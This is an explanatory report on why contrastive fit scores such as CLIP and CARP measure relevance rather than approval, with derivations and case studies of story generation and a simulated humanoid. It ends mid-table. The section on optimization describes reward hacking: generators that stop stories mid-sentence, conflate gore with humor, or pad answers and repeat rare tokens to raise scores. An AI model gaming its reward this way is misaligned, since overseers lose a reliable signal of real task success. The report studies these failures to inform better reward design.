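# When a Preference Model Measures Relevance Rather Than Endorsement

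## What a similarity score measures and what approval requires

Many automatic judges of stories, pictures and answers score how well a description, such as a caption, an instruction or a line from a review, applies to an output. People often use this fit score as a stand-in for approval, meaning a person's judgment that an output is good or better than another. But an output can have a high fit score without being approved of at all. Suppose a reviewer writes of a short story that "the violence is gratuitous", and the story is full of pointless bloodshed. The remark fits the story very well, but it is a complaint. A program that searched for stories with a high score on that remark would collect the kind of stories this reviewer wanted less of.

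Nobody would pick that remark as a target, but the same arithmetic scores the remarks people do pick, and nothing in it marks a remark as praise or blame. How much this matters depends on what the score measures and what people's approval depends on. Only the first of these has a fairly exact mathematical answer.

### Embeddings, rewards and preference models

To compare a sentence with a photograph, a program first uses a model to turn each into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually several hundred) that represents it, and then compares the lists. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. The usual measure of fit is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. CLIP, a family of models for images and captions, has one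 encoder for images and another for captions. Both produce arrows in the same space, so any image can be compared with any caption. CARP, a model for evaluating stories that was trained on reviews, does the same for stories and remarks about them.

A fit score can be used to sort finished outputs or as the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, gets a number for each one (the reward), and changes to get higher numbers. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) group learned rewards by the kind of human input behind them. Their "learning from goals" category covers rewards that measure how close the current situation is to a stated goal, including the similarity between a text embedding and a video embedding. Learning from preferences is a separate category, in which people say which of two attempts they like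 better and a model learns to predict their answers. This report calls such a model a preference model, meaning one that is meant to score outputs in the order in which people would prefer them. Engineers who work on chatbots mostly call it a "reward model".

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe for chatbots, which starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers collect human comparisons, fit a preference model to them, and then train the language model to score well on it. A fit score can replace the preference model's score in the last step without any change to the training algorithm, which uses one number per attempt regardless of its source. This is convenient, but it also means that a measure of relevance can take the place of a measure of endorsement.

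### The score that contrastive training aims at

CLIP and its relatives get their scores from contrastive training, which raises the score of pairs that occurred together and lowers the score of mismatched pairs. The standard loss (the quantity that training makes small) comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who named it InfoNCE. Write $x$ for an output, $c$ for a description and $s(x,c)$ for the score. Take one description and $N$ outputs. One of the outputs really came with $c$, and the others come at random from the whole collection. The loss is

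$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,c)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(x_j,c)}}\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the true partner and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many such draws. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and works as the model's probability that $x_i$ is the partner. So the training task is a multiple-choice question with $N$ options.

Which score does best at it? The derivation takes only a few lines. A loss of this form is at its lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so it is enough to work out the true ones. If $x_i$ is the partner, then $x_i$ came from $p(x|c)$, the distribution of outputs that go with $c$, and every other candidate came from the general distribution $p(x)$. The probability of that whole arrangement is $p(x_i|c)\prod_{l\neq i}p(x_l)$. Divide it by the sum of the same expression over all $N$ candidates, cancel the product of all the $p(x_l)$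 from top and bottom, and what remains is

$$P(x_i \text{ is the partner}) = \frac{p(x_i|c)/p(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(x_j|c)/p(x_j)}.$$

This has the same shape as the fraction in the loss, so $e^{s(x,c)}$ has to be proportional to $p(x|c)/p(x)$. By Bayes' rule that ratio equals $p(c|x)/p(c)$, and the ideal score is therefore

$$s^*(x,c) = \log\frac{p(c|x)}{p(c)} + h(c).$$

This log ratio measures how much more often people say $c$ of this output than they say it in general. It no longer depends on the number of candidates. Statisticians call it pointwise mutual information.

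The loss does not constrain the leftover term $h(c)$, because adding the same amount to every option in a multiple-choice question changes no probability. This is harmless while $c$ stays fixed, since the term shifts all outputs equally.

The reverse question is more worrying. The model gets one output and has to pick its description out of $N$, so by the same reasoning the free term is some function $g(x)$ of the output. Training in that direction alone could add five points to story A's score on every description. The loss would not change, but A would have an advantage over other stories on any target. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, remove this kind of free term by adding an option to the question, roughly "none of these". This recovers the exact ratio, but it did not improve results on the downstream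 tasks they tried.

CLIP removes the problem differently, by averaging the losses for the two directions. A score that is optimal in both directions must equal both the log ratio plus $h(c)$ and the log ratio plus $g(x)$. Then $h(c)=g(x)$ for every pairing, so both must be the same constant, and adding one constant to the scores of all outputs and descriptions doesn't change any ranking. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (Zhang, Wada and colleagues, 2023) proved that the log ratio plus a constant is optimal for the two-way loss, and *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to CLIP.

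So for a fixed description $c$, the ideal score ranks outputs by $p(c|x)$, the probability that people say $c$ about them. Training data contain only the remarks people made, and people don't make every remark that would be true. For example, a beautifully written story with an outrageous ending may get reviews that discuss only the ending.

Real encoders only approximate this ideal, and Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons. First, the similarity scores form a table with a row for every output and a column for every description. If embeddings have $d$ dimensions, the table can contain at most $d+1$ independent patterns (its rank), while the ideal table may need as many as there are items. Some entries then have to be wrong. Second, the optimization problem is non-convex, so training may not reach the best score the encoders could express. Their remedy represents each item by a weighted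 set of points instead of a single vector. With the smaller of their two training sets, it raised the average accuracy of simple classifiers built on the embeddings from 67.0% to 69.0% over 13 image benchmarks. Using a single vector therefore does seem to lower accuracy a little, at least for classification.

Even small errors can matter. CLIP multiplies the cosine by a scaling factor before it enters the loss. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) puts that factor at almost 100. If the model reached its ideal, a gap of 0.01 between two cosines would mean that people say $c$ about 2.7 times as often of one picture as of the other.

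### The same loss with different pairs

Most preference models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Every output $a$ has a hidden strength $u(a)$, and

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}},$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If readers split evenly between two stories, the strengths are equal. If three readers in four prefer $a$, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only differences count: as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every strength leaves all the predictions where they were. To fit the model, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and training minimizes $-\log\sigma(u(\text{chosen})-u(\text{rejected}))$.

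Lambert calls this loss contrastive, and it has the same form as InfoNCE with $N=2$. The InfoNCE fraction is then $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, which equals $\sigma(s_1-s_2)$, the Bradley-Terry probability. A model of relevance and a model of preference therefore differ in their training pairs, not in this formula. In CLIP's training, the winner is the picture that came with the caption, and the loser is a picture that came with another caption. In preference training, both answers may suit the prompt well, and the winner is the one that somebody liked better.

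In another example Lambert mentions, some researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on pairs of answers to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. The loss and the kind of model were the same, but the training now pushed correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of which answer readers would have preferred.

Approval data contain errors too. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. They also trained ten preference models on one Anthropic dataset, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the models' judgments of each pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average went against the human label. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the most negative averages improved accuracy on held-out data, which suggests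 that many of those labels were wrong. Yu and colleagues add that the Bradley-Terry formula may describe people's choices poorly, and they list alternatives, including some that give more weight to the critical moments of an attempt.

Still, $u$ is a noisy estimate of the right quantity, and better labels make it more accurate. A fit score trained on better captions gets closer to $\log[p(c|x)/p(c)]$, which is the right quantity only if the description is a good proxy for approval.

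### Two stories and two remarks

Suppose the complaint "the violence is gratuitous" makes up 1% of reviews across all stories and 10% of the reviews of story A. Its ideal score on A is ln(0.10/0.01) = ln 10, about 2.3. Story B gets the complaint at the general rate, so the complaint's score on B is ln 1 = 0. The praise "I couldn't put it down" makes up 5% of all reviews, 10% of A's and 20% of B's.

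| Target description | Share of all reviews | Share of A's reviews | Score of A | Share of B's reviews | Score of B | Story favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the violence is gratuitous" | 1% | 10% | 2.30 | 1% | 0 | A |
| "I couldn't put it down" | 5% | 10% | 0.69 | 20% | 1.39 | B |

Both rows measure fit correctly. B scores higher when the praise is the target, which most people would call sensible, and A scores higher, by a wider margin, when the complaint is the target.

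The two remarks are equally common among A's reviews, at 10% each, but the complaint scores more than three times as high because it is rarer in general and therefore more distinctive of A. A perfect scorer would rank the complaint as the better description of A.

Suppose a developer wants a single number and adds the two scores, on the theory that a story that draws strong reactions is a good story. A gets 3.00 and B gets 1.39. If the developer subtracts the complaint score instead, A gets −1.61 and B still gets 1.39. The sign determines which story ranks higher, and the developer has to choose it because contrastive training doesn't determine it.

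Common praise also has a lower maximum score. Since $p(c|x)$ can't exceed 1, no output can score above $-\ln p(c)$, which is 4.6 for the complaint and 3.0 for the praise. If "I liked it" appeared in half of all reviews, it could never score above 0.69, even on a story where every reviewer said it. At CLIP's scaling, the difference between an average story and a universally liked one would then be 0.007 of cosine, and ordinary encoder error could easily exceed that.

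A preference model would start from different data, such as readers' choices between the two stories. If ninety out of a hundred readers prefer B, then $u(B)-u(A)$ is ln 9, about 2.2. The percentages in the table do not determine that figure. For example, subscribers to a horror magazine might complain about the violence in A and still, on the whole, choose to read A.

### When fit tracks approval

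For a fixed description, the ideal score rises whenever $p(c|x)$ rises. So ranking outputs by fit gives the same order as ranking them by approval exactly when people are more likely to say $c$ about the outputs they approve of more. In practice, this requires three conditions.

For a description to indicate approval, people must use it only when they approve. "I couldn't put it down" comes close, though people sometimes say it sarcastically. "Dark" and "the ending surprised me" don't, since fans and critics of a grim novel use both.

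The description also has to cover everything that matters. Relevance is usually only part of approval. A widely used set of instructions for language models that judge chatbots, which Lambert reprints, lists factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". Wang and colleagues give an example in which relevance doesn't help. A user asks for a singer's home address. One answer supplies an address, as requested, and the other refuses because that would be illegal and unethical. The human label favors the refusal, and the ten preference models score it 9.16 higher on average, which is a preference of more than 99.9% under the Bradley-Terry formula.

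The last condition is that the score must change when a statement's polarity changes, that is, when it switches between affirming and denying or between praise and complaint. "The violence is never gratuitous" shares nearly all its words with the complaint, and if an encoder gives the two sentences nearly the same embedding, a search for restrained stories will return the bloody ones. CLIP is well known to have trouble with captions that contain "not". Unlike the other conditions, this one depends only on how good the scorer is. People do not say the two sentences about the same stories, so the ideal score distinguishes them by definition. A better encoder does not fix a description that critics also use or that leaves out half of the job.

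For some tasks these requirements are easy to meet, because the person only wants the description to be true. Uchiyama and colleagues wanted an image model that would be good at recognizing pets, food or flowers, and they had a large general collection of captioned images to train it on. They weighted each image by how well it matched a short prompt such as "A photo of pets", as scored by an existing CLIP model. Midway through training, the resulting model scored 2 to 8 percentage points higher on a standard pet dataset than an unweighted model at the same stage. A pet photo is useful for this purpose whether or not anyone likes it, so a fit score is the right tool.

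### Three kinds of error

A false positive is an output that scores high but does not do what was wanted. Suppose an editor wants stories with a clever twist and uses "the ending surprised me" as the target description. A story that stops mid-sentence because its file was truncated also has a surprising ending, so it could score high without having a clever twist.

A false negative is the opposite case, where an output does what was wanted but gets a low score. Suppose the editor now wants funny stories and scores submissions against "this is hilarious". One submission is a deadpan account of a divorce. Its readers laugh all the way through, but their reviews discuss the divorce, so the story gets a low score.

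In the literature on contrastive training, "false negative" also refers to a fault in the training data, where a pair is treated as mismatched although the description applies. This report calls such a pair a mislabeled mismatch. Uesaka and colleagues observe that "a photo of dogs" could caption many images, and that a picture of poodles should match several captions. If a picture captioned "a photo of poodles" is in the same batch as another picture captioned "a photo of dogs", the loss pushes down the score between the poodle picture and "a photo of dogs", even though poodles are dogs.

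With unlimited data, the ideal score already accounts for such collisions. The random candidates come from the same collection as everything else, so $p(c)$ includes them, which is why common descriptions have a low maximum score. But a real training run sees a limited number of batches, so a match mislabeled as a mismatch can teach the encoders a distinction that isn't real.

### What happens under optimization

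If a person uses a fit score to pick the best of ten finished stories, only the false positives among those ten can do damage. Reinforcement learning is a harsher test of the score because it produces new outputs throughout the run and reinforces those that score well. A type of false positive that appears once in ten thousand stories can therefore become the model's normal output. A story generator rewarded for "the ending surprised me" might well learn to stop in mid-sentence. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that does not achieve, or even harms, what the reward stood for.

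Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets better at earning the reward, even on new examples, but the higher reward no longer reflects progress toward the goal. This happens with preference models too. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. A preference model that matched people's preferences perfectly could not be exploited in this way, but a fit score that matched its own ideal perfectly still could be, because stories that stop in mid-sentence do surprise people.

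Researchers define reward hacking in slightly different ways. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines it as finding behavior that maximizes the proxy while lowering the true reward. It also reports a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe from this only if one of the two reward functions is constant (presumably excluding proxies that rank all behavior exactly as the true reward does). Taken strictly, this result makes almost every proxy hackable, so it is little help in choosing between two of them.

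*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is easier to apply. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference behavior, such as the model's behavior before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the behavior that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference behavior does. For the story generator, the test would be whether readers like its stories less after training than before.

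In an actual run, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for a rise in the proxy from one step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. According to the paper, this check can miss exploits that are present from the start or that raise the proxy without changing quality. It also advises against subtracting one measure from the other unless they share a scale. A fit score and approval don't, because a fit score is a scaled cosine and approval is a share of readers. Anyone who trains against a fit score therefore has to track people's judgments of the same outputs separately, starting before training.

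## CARP, a story critic trained on reviews

CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing) is the clearest case of a fit score that researchers called a preference model. It began as a tool for evaluating stories. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cut the CARP*, wanted something cheaper than human readers and harder to game than the usual automatic measures. They trained a model on passages from unpublished stories and editors' comments on them, so that it could score how well any remark fits any short passage.

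In 2022 a follow-up paper used CARP's score to train a story generator and described CARP as a "general purpose preference model". But CARP was trained on feedback from editors who mostly told writers what to fix and did not choose between stories. EleutherAI, the open research group that built CARP, says more accurately on its website that the goal is to learn the relationships between passages and written feedback on them.

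### A dataset made mostly of complaints

The Story-Critique dataset contains 1,378,696 critiques of more than 80,000 stories. Each critique refers to a specific passage, and the two form a training pair. The writers did not want their full stories made public, and the sites that hosted the data wanted to remain anonymous. The researchers therefore left the dataset with the hosts, so outsiders can't inspect it freely.

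Critiques often quote the passages they discuss, so a model could match the two by looking for shared words without learning what the critiques mean. To prevent this, Matiana and colleagues found the longest run of words that each critique shared with its passage and replaced it with a placeholder if it had at least four words. They left shorter matches in place because ordinary two- and three-word phrases appear in many passages. They also replaced characters' names with generic ones, since an unusual name would reveal the match just as easily.

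They then removed about 75,000 pairs in which the passage or the critique had fewer than eight characters, including critiques like "lol" and "good". This filter made sense for contrastive training, because "good" gives no clue about which passage it belongs to, but the filter also removed some of the clearest statements of approval an editor can make.

The remaining critiques were mostly negative. A sentiment classifier labeled only 32% of them as positive, compared with 67% of replies to stories in WritingPrompts, a collection from Reddit. The classifier could only choose between positive and negative, so some of the critiques it labeled negative were probably neutral suggestions, such as corrections to commas. Still, the negative critiques were on average twice as long as the positive ones, and Matiana and colleagues reasonably concluded that they were more informative.

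In about two pairs out of three, training pulled a passage toward a remark about something wrong with it. Such remarks are useful in an editor's comments, but they meant that a high score between a passage and its own reviews often showed that CARP had matched the passage with the right complaint.

### How well CARP matched reviews to passages

CARP has the same design as CLIP, except that both encoders read text. One encoder reads passages and the other reads critiques. Both started as copies of RoBERTa, an existing language model, and each produces embeddings of 2,048 numbers.

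Each training step used a batch of 2,048 pairs. The model scored every passage in the batch against every critique, for about 4.2 million scores in all, and training raised the scores of the 2,048 true pairs relative to the rest. The researchers compared three model sizes after 1,400 steps, a little over two passes through the data. The smallest model, with 58 million parameters, matched 14.2% of held-out pairs correctly. The middle one, with 252 million, matched 14.8%, and the largest, with 715 million, matched 17.6%.

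Whether 17.6% is good depends on the number of options. The researchers held out 1,000 pairs for this test, and the model presumably had to find the true partner among all 1,000, though the paper does not say so explicitly. A random guess would then be right 0.1% of the time. The reported losses fit this reading. A model that gives $N$ options equal probability has a loss of $\ln N$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 options and 4.6 for 100. The smallest model had a loss of 5.06 but still picked the right answer 14% of the time. With only 100 options, that loss would be worse than the loss from equal probabilities, so the pool was almost certainly much larger than 100.

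CARP was therefore far better than chance at this task but missed more than four times out of five, though some of those misses probably weren't mistakes.

### One critique, many passages

Editors often repeat stock advice such as "Show, don't tell," which applies to many passages. Suppose it suits one passage in a hundred. If an editor wrote it about one passage in a batch of 2,048 pairs, it would also suit about 20 of the others. Training wrongly treats those 20 as mismatches and pushes their scores down. In a test with 1,000 passages, the remark would suit about ten equally well, so even a perfect judge of fit would pick the one the editor wrote it about only a tenth of the time.

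The paper contains some unintentional evidence of how repetitive the critiques were. As a baseline, the researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, to write critiques in the style of the dataset, and they printed its comments on seven short passages. Four of the comments, on passages about a drive to the beach, a hike, a train ride and a walk in the rain, advise the writer to cut something, in almost the same words.

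Researchers have found many matches wrongly labeled as mismatches in other datasets. *ECCV Caption* (2022) rechecked part of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and found 8.47 times as many matching images and 3.58 times as many matching captions as the original labels listed. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to check training data for search engines. In MS MARCO, the largest dataset it checked, 326,301 of 485,823 training pairs came with at least one supposedly irrelevant passage that did answer the query. That is 67%, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 56%.

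CARP's rate was probably lower than MS MARCO's. The search datasets use "hard negatives", wrong answers chosen because they resemble the right one, while CARP's mismatches were whatever else was in the batch. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that random batches also contain accidental matches, but far fewer. But *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that they become likely in large batches or narrow domains, and CARP had both. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes an extreme case, a dataset that sorts memes into only two categories, so that a batch drawn from it alone is full of wrongly labeled mismatches. The researchers mixed it with three other datasets before drawing batches.

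A more direct repair is to leave suspicious mismatches out of the loss. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops any that are too similar to the true match. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings* (2026) found no consistent gain from this unless training also replaced the dropped mismatches with better ones. Thakur and colleagues got more from relabeling. Counting the wrongly rejected passages as correct answers raised average search quality by 0.7 points for a small model and 1.4 for a larger one, on a 100-point scale. Only deleting those passages raised the small model's score by 0.3 points and lowered the larger one's by 0.2.

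Mislabeled mismatches probably made CARP somewhat less accurate, particularly on common remarks, because training kept lowering their scores. (Image rewards show a similar effect with details that nobody requested.) But cleaner labels would only have made CARP better at matching complaints to passages.

### Nine remarks and seven stories

To find out whether CARP agreed with people, Matiana and colleagues recruited 200 participants online. Each read three of seven short stories and chose remarks that applied, from the same list of nine:

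- This kind of drags on.
- This is a bit too short.
- This is too cheery.
- This is really depressing.
- This is really exciting.
- This is boring.
- This ending leaves things too open.
- This ending feels abrupt.
- Could use more visual imagery.

Participants chose 3.2 remarks on average. The researchers turned the vote counts into a distribution over the nine remarks. They then averaged CARP's scores over paraphrases of each remark, turned the nine averages for the story into a second distribution, and measured how similar the two distributions were.

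This test measures whether CARP and the participants would describe a story in the same way, which makes it a fair test of a fit score. The paper introduces it as a test of which model "more closely models the preferences of a human reader", but seven of the nine remarks are complaints. "Really exciting" is praise, and "really depressing" could be praise or complaint, depending on the story. A participant who loved a quiet story about a fishing trip could not express that with any of the nine remarks.

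All three sizes of CARP beat the three GPT-J baselines on this test, and the larger sizes did better. For some stories, the similarity between the largest model's distribution and the participants' reached 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the test covered only seven stories. The method also converts votes into weights with an exponential function, so if it used raw vote counts, as the description suggests, a remark with three more votes than another got about 20 times its weight. The comparison would then have depended almost entirely on the one or two most popular remarks for each story.

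The list of nine remarks also left out inconsistency, which may have been the most obvious fault. The seven passages GPT-J commented on are probably the test stories, and at least three of them contradict themselves. In one, a woman drives to the beach in a sports car and climbs off a motorcycle when she arrives. In another, a baker who forgot to buy eggs finds three in the fridge. In a third, a man enjoys a snowy hike because there are no bugs, then suffers from the summer heat and the bugs.

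An appendix to the CARP paper points out that editors in the dataset often added a smiley face when they liked a passage, so a "review" consisting of a smiley works as a target description for approval. This comes much closer to a preference model than using "this is really exciting" does, but it depends on editors not using smileys to soften criticism, and the appendix gives no figures on how well it worked. The same appendix suggests "Show, don't tell" as a detector for passages with too little action, so a high score for that review indicates a flaw.

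### Training a story generator on the score

In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato, one of CARP's authors, recalled being enthusiastic about critiques only for evaluation at first; the idea of training on them came later. Castricato had tried them in 2021 with PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, and said that "it was not ready whatsoever". The available software was buggy and abandoned.

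By 2022 the method worked well enough for researchers to try it on GPT-2, a language model with about 750 million parameters. They first trained the model on ROCStories, a collection of very simple stories. Then they gave it a few opening words, let it write a continuation, and used CARP to score the result against a target description. PPO adjusted the model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The published settings include an option to maximize or minimize the score, which someone had to set for each description.

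The results varied a lot with the description. For some criteria, the generator exploited the score until its output collapsed, and for others it learned nothing. In preliminary experiments, the model often conflated extreme violence with humor. The paper doesn't trace the cause. Perhaps editors joke about over-the-top violence, or point out when violence is unintentionally funny. In either case, gory passages would appear with remarks about humor in the training data, and CARP would have learned a real pattern in what editors write.

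The sample stories in the paper's appendix show milder versions of the same problem. The generator trained toward "good" characters relied heavily on one sign of goodness: five of its ten printed stories mention homeless people or a homeless shelter. In one, a man gives a homeless man money and gum. Three of the five printed stories for "evil" contain the word, and two of these open by stating that the story was about an evil clown or an evil man. The description "evil" fits these stories, but calling a character evil is a poor substitute for portraying a villain.

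### The repair, step by step

The researchers responded with a version called CARP CoOp, which sorts passages into a few fixed classes that they derived from the critiques. It no longer compares a passage with whatever remark a user types in.

The researchers first ran critiques through CARP's review encoder and compressed the resulting embeddings from 2,048 dimensions to two, using a method that tries to keep neighbors together. A clustering algorithm then found 91 dense clusters. The algorithm can leave critiques out as noise, and the researchers chose two dimensions because that left out the smallest share. They read samples from the clusters and named them by hand, merging some that overlapped and dropping others that had no clear theme. Some clusters were about subject matter, such as horses or trains. Others were about faults, such as confusing dialogue or "info-dump", an editor's term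 for too much explanation at once. For each promising cluster, the researchers averaged the original embeddings to get a center point.

From these they chose six classes that lay far apart: family, music, accidents, religion, fighting and imagery (vivid visual description). They then used CARP to label passages. If a passage's critique was close enough to one of the six centers, they gave the passage that class, and otherwise they discarded the pair. They kept 1,000 passages per class, because with unequal numbers the model overfitted to the common classes and gave a weak signal for the rare ones.

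The labels were soft, meaning each passage got a share of every class based on how close its critique was to each center. A brawl at a wedding might count as 60% fighting and 30% family, with the rest spread over the other four classes. The researchers used soft labels because many stories fit several classes. Soft labels also solve part of the problem of mislabeled mismatches, since training no longer treats the brawl as a complete mismatch for "family".

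The last ingredient, which gives the method its name, is CoOp (context optimization), a technique other researchers had developed for CLIP. CLIP users normally write a prompt by hand, such as "a photo of a dog", and the results depend on the wording. CoOp replaces the words around the class name with lists of numbers that training can adjust. CARP CoOp learned one set of these lists for all classes, plus an embedding for each class, while CARP's embedding layers stayed frozen. Training adjusted the lists and class embeddings until the predicted shares matched the soft labels as closely as possible.

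For a passage $x$ and a desired class $k$, the story generator's new reward was in essence

$$R(x) = \log p(k|x),$$

where $p(k|x)$ is the share that CARP CoOp assigns to class $k$. This differs from a cosine in two useful ways. The shares add up to 1, so a passage gains by being about fighting rather than about the other five subjects. And the reward can't rise above zero. Once a passage is clearly about fighting, there is little left to gain by adding more of it, which may be part of the reason why the new reward was harder to exploit.

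The researchers built a second version for moral character, with the classes good, neutral and evil. Its labels came from GPT-J's judgments of stories in the existing Moral Stories dataset.

The repair mostly avoided the problem of approval. The 91 clusters included plenty of editorial judgments, but the six classes the researchers picked contain almost none. "Music", for example, is neither praise nor blame. The paper describes its results as a kind of upper bound because the six classes were unusually well separated. A writer who wants less confusing dialogue would need one of the other clusters, and would again have to decide whether to raise or lower the score.

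### What 25 readers were asked

To test the repair, the researchers had 25 people each read 44 short passages. For each passage, readers chose the best description from a list of labels. A generator's score is the share of cases in which readers chose its target label.

The experiment compared CARP and CARP CoOp with two alternatives. The first, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model to steer each word choice, and was applied to the same GPT-2. The second, GPT-NeoX, is a language model with 20 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2. It got no extra training, only a prompt with the desired criterion and an opening sentence.

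| Labels to choose from | Random guess | GeDi | GPT-NeoX | CARP | CARP CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six topics | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.615 |
| Good, neutral or evil character | 0.333 | 0.561 | 0.460 | 0.506 | 0.675 |

CARP CoOp came first on both lists. It lost to GPT-NeoX on only one topic, religion. The original CARP beat GPT-NeoX on topics but did worse than GeDi on moral character.

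The study was small, so the differences between generators are uncertain. If the passages were spread evenly, each generator got about 180 judgments on topics and 90 on moral character. CARP CoOp's lead over the original CARP would then be roughly 1.6 standard errors on topics, which could be chance, and 2.4 on moral character, which is more convincing. Readers agreed with each other fairly well overall (0.74), but less on imagery (0.58).

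The follow-up paper labels these figures "human preference" and reports that people preferred its generator to a model 20 times as large. But the readers only said what the stories were about, so someone who hated every passage could still give CARP CoOp a perfect score. The figures therefore don't show that people liked its stories better, which is what "preferred" ordinarily means.

Some of the printed samples make this easy to imagine. The paper's example for imagery describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness" and mentions tentacles, hooked fingers and a "palpifer-like body". Any reader would recognize the attempt at visual description, and many would want less of it. The eight printed fighting stories are easy to recognize as fights, but they describe nearly the same fight each time. Five contain a punch, including one that begins, "And so, the angel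 punched me in the face", and two of the others contain a swung bat.

This approach is reasonable for a system meant for people who want a certain kind of story. A user who asks for a fight scene prefers a story with a fight in it, and the system satisfies that preference if the story has one. Asking whether a stranger can recognize the fight is then a fair test of control, and perhaps a better one than asking whether the stranger enjoys fight scenes. The result is impressive by this standard, because GPT-NeoX had the instruction in its prompt and still missed it about half the time. EleutherAI later turned its CARP code toward controllable code generation, where users also often want a specific property.

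This defense applies to a preference for a property, but not to a claim about which stories people prefer. A user who asks for a fight scene presumably wants a good one, and to test for that, readers would have to compare stories that both contain a fight.

More recent work on stories does make such comparisons. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), professional screenwriters read a narrative context and two possible continuations, chose the better one and explained why, producing a test set of 500 pairs. Critiques are still useful. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to improve a model that judges answers, but tests the model on people's choices, including 2,480 comparisons between Reddit stories.

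Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, give some idea of how much relevance matters in choices like these. They collected 1,133 cases in which one story beat three others written for the same premise. In most cases, four language models ranked the stories and people checked the result. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, picked the winner 66.3% of the time, and a preference model they trained on about 100,000 pairs of better and worse stories reached 75.0%. They also identified which of five qualities most clearly set each winner apart. Creativity came first, with 292 cases, and relevance came last, with 136 (12%). All four stories in a case answered the same premise, so most of them were probably relevant enough, and the choice usually depended on another quality.

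## A simulated humanoid trained with CLIP

CARP's target descriptions covered only part of what readers want from a story. For some goals, a description leaves out much less. If someone wants a robot to kneel, and the description "a humanoid robot kneeling" fits it, the robot has done the job. The remaining question is whether the encoder can recognize kneeling.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a humanoid robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The standard task there is standing up, with a reward formula based on the height of the robot's center of mass. A formula for sitting in the lotus position would be much harder to write, so the researchers described the task in a sentence instead. At each step, a program rendered a picture of the robot, and the reward was the cosine similarity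 between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the sentence. The researchers call this method VLM-RM, for vision-language model as reward model. Training ran for 10 million steps without human feedback, using the first sentences the researchers tried.

### Removing what the sentence is not about

A picture's embedding depends on much more than the pose, including the floor, the lighting and the robot's color. The researchers' optional remedy, goal-baseline regularization, adds a neutral description such as "a humanoid robot". Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the picture, the goal and the neutral description, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

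$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to $s$, and $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

The formula is easier to read after splitting the gap between $s$ and $g$ into a part along the line, of length $p$, and a part at right angles to it, of length $q$. It then becomes

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 q^2\right).$$

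With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary cosine. As $\alpha$ rises, differences at right angles to the line count for less, and at $\alpha=1$ they don't count at all.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, standing for "robot", "kneeling" and "background", and let $b=(1,0,0)$ and $g=(0.8,0.6,0)$. A picture of a kneeling robot against a distracting background might have the embedding $(0.48,0.36,0.8)$. For this picture $p^2=0.016$ and $q^2=0.784$, so nearly all of the gap comes from the background.

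| Picture | Embedding | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling robot, distracting background | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Standing robot, plain background | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
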